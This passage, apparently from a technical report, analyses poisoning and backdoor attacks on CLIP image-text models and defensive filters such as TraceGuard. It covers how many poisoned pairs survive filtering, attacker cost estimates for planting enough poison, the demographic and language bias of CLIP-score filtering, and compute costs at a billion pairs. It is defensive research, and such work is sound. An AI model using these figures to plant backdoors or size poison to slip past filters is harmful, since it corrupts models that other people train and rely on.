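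### Does the number or the rate matter?

Whether 1,600 poisoned pairs are dangerous depends partly on whether an attack needs a certain number of pairs or a certain share of the corpus. The table compares these 1,600 pairs with attacks researchers have carried out on CLIP models.

| Attack | Corpus | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | CC3M | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
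| Targeted poisoning | YFCC subset | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Targeted poisoning | LAION-400M | 1,000 per image | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 images |
| Patch backdoor | CC3M | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |
| Left after filtering in the example | 1 billion pairs | 1,600 | 0.00017% | unknown |

If all 1,600 pairs targeted one image, they would be a serious risk whether number or rate matters. There are more of them than in any targeted attack in the table, and their rate is higher than in the two smaller attacks. If they were split evenly among 100 unrelated attacks, each would have only 16 pairs, and the risk would depend much more on which measure matters.

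The first two rows don't settle that, because attacks with 15 pairs succeeded less often than attacks with three at the same poison rate, which neither view predicts. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure each success rate, so 40% and 20% correspond to about 13 and 6 successes, and the difference could be due to chance.

For the backdoor, the best evidence is their experiment with smaller parts of CC3M, but it doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the corpus matters. An attack with 300 poisoned pairs worked equally well at every corpus size, which suggests that the number matters, but its poison rate never went below 0.01%. An attack with 75 pairs weakened only when the corpus grew beyond a million pairs and its poison rate fell from 0.0075% to about 0.004%.

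A minimum rate somewhere between 0.004% and 0.0075% would therefore explain all of these results. In a corpus of a billion pairs, a backdoor would then need roughly 40,000 to 75,000 surviving poisoned pairs, and 1,600 would be far too few. A minimum number that rises slowly with corpus size would also fit the results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to plant 300 poisoned pairs in a corpus of 10 million or more.

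Other results make it risky to rely on a fixed minimum rate:

- **Model size.** Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters the attack sometimes worked, and with 30 million it worked consistently. Trainers with billions of pairs usually train much larger models, which may need less poison.
- **Attack design.** With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch that was always in the same corner made images' embeddings noticeably more similar, while a randomly placed patch had almost no effect. Above 300 pairs, random placement worked better. An attacker can choose the version that suits the number of pairs he expects to survive.
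- **Competing clean pairs.** Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pairs Nightshade needed rose with the number of clean pairs about the same concept. A patch that appears nowhere else has no such competition, however large the corpus is.

Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grows, so a larger corpus doesn't necessarily dilute a backdoor. The finding may not hold for CLIP, because language models learn from text alone and have a different training objective.

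The attacker can also plant more pairs to make up for the filter. At a recall of 98.4%, 1.6% of poisoned pairs survive, so the attacker would have to plant 18,750 pairs for 300 to remain, or about 190 for three to remain. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would buy control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, though not of their captions. If an attack needs only a few hundred surviving pairs, this filter makes it more expensive but still affordable.

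### When the missed pairs are enough

Li and colleagues directly tested whether the poisoned pairs that a filter misses are enough for an attack to work. For the ToxicTextCLIP and TokenSwap attacks, they trained the same kind of model on five versions of the corpus, deleting different pairs each time.

| Pairs deleted | ToxicTextCLIP: attack success | ToxicTextCLIP: clean accuracy | TokenSwap: attack success | TokenSwap: clean performance |
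|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 83.0% | 76.8% | 55.0% |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard deleted | 94.4% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 28.2% |
| TraceGuard's choice | 91.7% | 81.6% | 6.3% | 93.9% |
| Only the poisoned pairs TraceGuard found | 79.0% | 85.0% | 6.5% | 93.9% |
| All poisoned pairs | 1.6% | 84.7% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

The recalls reported for ToxicTextCLIP are all multiples of 1/900, which suggests that its corpus contained 900 poisoned pairs. If so, TraceGuard found 822 and missed 78. Deleting the 822 lowered the attack's success by only two points, and also deleting the other 78 lowered it by another 77 points.

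TraceGuard's recall was about the same on TokenSwap (92.1%) as on ToxicTextCLIP (91.3%). This implies that it missed 118 of TokenSwap's 1,500 poisoned pairs, more than for ToxicTextCLIP, but these were not enough to sustain the attack. So neither the recall nor the number of missed pairs is enough to predict whether an attack will survive filtering.

Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences mean little. The unfiltered ToxicTextCLIP attack succeeded 81.2% of the time here but 93.1% in the main comparison. That gap is about as large as the difference between deleting everything TraceGuard selected and deleting only the poison it found. But noise of this size can't explain the drop in ToxicTextCLIP's success rate from 79% to 1.6%.

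The 78 missed pairs made up about 0.08% of the remaining corpus, hundreds of times the rate left in the billion-pair example, so the experiment doesn't show that 78 poisoned pairs would work among a billion.

### Accuracy after filtering

Losing 5.4% of the clean data would probably have little effect on average accuracy. In the eight attacks on models that match images with text, filtering with TraceGuard changed performance on clean tasks by −4.6 to +6.6 points, an average gain of about 0.4. Huang and colleagues deleted 10% of CC3M, and accuracy changed by at most about a point. These experiments used small corpora, and someone training on a billion pairs has more redundant data to lose.

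The two fine-tuning attacks Shadowcast and MP-Nav seem to be exceptions. After TraceGuard filtered their corpora, clean accuracy fell by 18.8 and 14.2 points. A natural explanation is that the filter deleted useful clean pairs, but Li and colleagues' controls point to another cause:

| Pairs deleted | Shadowcast: clean accuracy | MP-Nav: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| TraceGuard's choice | 72.0% | 74.5% |
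| All poisoned pairs and no clean ones | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard deleted | 93.0% | 82.3% |

Accuracy fell even further when the researchers deleted only the poisoned pairs, which for MP-Nav were about 20 of some 3,500. Those pairs must have helped the models on the clean test, perhaps because their accurate captions taught the models about the concepts or the form of answer the test required. A trainer who sees accuracy fall after filtering therefore can't conclude that the filter deleted too many clean pairs.

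### Who the CLIP score excludes

Average accuracy can stay the same even if a filter removes much of the data about a small group. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined this effect in DataComp's CLIP-score filter. They applied the filter to the benchmark's smallest pool, which has 12.8 million pairs. Like Gadre and colleagues, they used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30% (3.84 million pairs, with a cut-off score of 0.243). They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that survived.

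The pool contains no information about the people in its images, so the researchers estimated it by running Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images. The software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Images with faces it labelled male passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher than images with faces it labelled female. The male group had 42.1% more images than the female group before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards.

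As a check, they compared the images' CLIP embeddings with those of a face database whose subjects had reported their own gender and race. The filter kept 847 of the 3,070 images this second method classified as male and 608 of the 2,444 it classified as female, so the male group went from 26% larger than the female group to 39% larger. The two methods give different sizes for the gap, but both show that the filter widened it.

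Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already under-represented. A similar pattern appeared when people were split by age. Among those the software judged to be under 20, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and passed more often. Among older people, men were more common and passed more often. Race followed the pattern less closely. Images that the second method labelled White made up about two thirds of the total, but those labelled Black had the highest pass rate and those labelled Asian the lowest.

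Pass rates also varied with the identity words in captions. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than those with other identity words. But 61% of captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed, about twice the rate for the whole pool, even though images labelled female had a below-average pass rate. Results from captions therefore can't be substituted for results from faces, or vice versa.

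Language probably had the largest effect. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English captions, and 48% of those passed. Since 30% of all pairs passed, the rate for other languages must have been about 20%, and English would make up about 57% of the filtered data. Websites with non-Western country domains also tended to have lower pass rates. Among English captions alone, the differences between countries were smaller and did not always appear.

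These results don't prove that the CLIP model treats two otherwise identical pairs differently because of who they show. Hong and colleagues note that some groups' images may come from websites with better alt-text. The software can also misjudge gender, age and race, and its errors may differ between groups. But if a filter removes fewer pairs from websites with good alt-text, the resulting dataset will still be uneven.

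No one seems to have run a similar audit on TraceGuard, and a filter that deletes 5% of a corpus may have a different effect from one that deletes 70%. TraceGuard also uses an OpenAI CLIP model, so it may have some of the same problems with languages other than English. In a mixture of clean datasets, it deleted 41% of one source and 6% of another. If a language had a million pairs in the billion-pair corpus, it would lose 54,000 at the average false-positive rate and 410,000 at 41%. The larger loss would raise the false-positive rate for the whole corpus by less than 0.04 percentage points.

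Such losses could also make the poisoned pairs that remain for a rare subject more effective, because fewer correct pairs would offset them. None of these studies measured attack success separately for common and rare subjects.

### Compute for a billion pairs

TraceGuard's computation has three main parts:

1. **Encoding.** A CLIP model computes embeddings for every image and caption. It also has to encode captions again with individual phrases removed, to measure the erasure gain. This takes time in proportion to the number of pairs.
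2. **Neighbour search.** The software finds ten similar images and ten similar captions for each pair. Above 30,000 pairs, TraceGuard replaces exact search with HNSW, an index that links similar embeddings and follows the links to find approximate neighbours.
3. **Scoring and selection.** The software calculates the six features, sorts the rankings and chooses what to delete. With ten neighbours, the disagreement feature has at most 100 two-step paths to follow from each pair in each order. Sorting makes the total for this part grow slightly faster than the corpus.

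Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with six H100 GPUs. They timed encoding and initial scoring together, and the later selection steps separately. On the largest corpus, with 591,753 pairs, the total was 3.2 to 3.9 hours, depending on the encoder.

They also fitted their timings to N<sup>b</sup>, where N is the number of pairs, and found that b was between 0.995 and 1.056 for encoding and initial scoring, and between 0.682 and 0.754 for selection. A billion pairs is about 1,690 times as many as in the largest test, so the table shows the measured times multiplied by 1,690<sup>b</sup> and, for comparison, by 1,690. Both estimates are calculated, not measured, and assume the same machine.

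| Stage | Measured, 591,753 pairs | 1 billion pairs, fitted growth | 1 billion pairs, proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and initial scoring | 79–107 minutes | 90–191 days | 93–126 days |
| Selection | 111–128 minutes | 12–24 days | 130–150 days |
| Total | 3.2–3.9 hours | 102–215 days | 223–276 days |

The fitted estimate for selection is almost certainly too low. Selection must read every pair and sort the rankings, so in a large corpus its time can't keep growing more slowly than the number of pairs. Small corpora probably lowered the fitted rate, because fixed start-up time makes up more of their running time. Between corpora of about 100,000 pairs and the largest one, selection time rose from 16–22 minutes to 111–128 minutes, roughly in proportion to size. The estimate in the last column, seven to nine months on one such machine, is therefore the better guide.

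If all six GPUs were busy throughout, that would be 32,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. Gadre and colleagues' largest training run took about 41,000, so the filter could use nearly as much GPU time as training the model. But much of the selection work may run on ordinary processors, in which case these figures overstate the GPU time. A better implementation could also be much faster, since TraceGuard's first stage handled only about 90 to 125 pairs per second. A CLIP-score filter needs just one pass through each encoder per pair. At an assumed 1,000 pairs per second on one GPU, it would take about 280 GPU-hours to filter a billion pairs.

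### Memory and splitting the corpus

The neighbour index may run out of memory before time becomes the main problem. TraceGuard's default CLIP model produces embeddings of 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, the image and caption embeddings for a billion pairs take up about 4.1 terabytes, and the index's links add to that. The six GPUs in the tests have 564 gigabytes of memory in total. The software can keep the index in ordinary memory or compress the embeddings, as Webster and colleagues did to find duplicates in LAION-2B. But compression makes the search less exact, and no one has measured how that affects TraceGuard's recall.

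A trainer could instead split the corpus at random into about 1,690 parts, each the size of the largest tested corpus, and filter them separately on many machines. The total work would stay about the same, and each index would fit in memory. But each part would contain only about 59 of the 100,000 poisoned pairs. That may be too few for a filter to detect their shared pattern, since TraceGuard missed nearly all of BadCLIP++'s 150 pairs in one mixed corpus. Grouping similar images would keep copies of a portrait in the same part, but it would still scatter unrelated photographs that carry the same patch.

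Huang's detector compares each image with a random batch, so it doesn't need a corpus-wide index. Scoring 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for a method based on training loss and 11.2 hours for one that searches each image for a small decisive pattern. Scoring time should grow in proportion to the corpus, so a billion pairs would take about 430 GPU-hours. However, the detector must first train a CLIP model on the suspect data. This took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and would account for nearly all of the GPU time at this scale.
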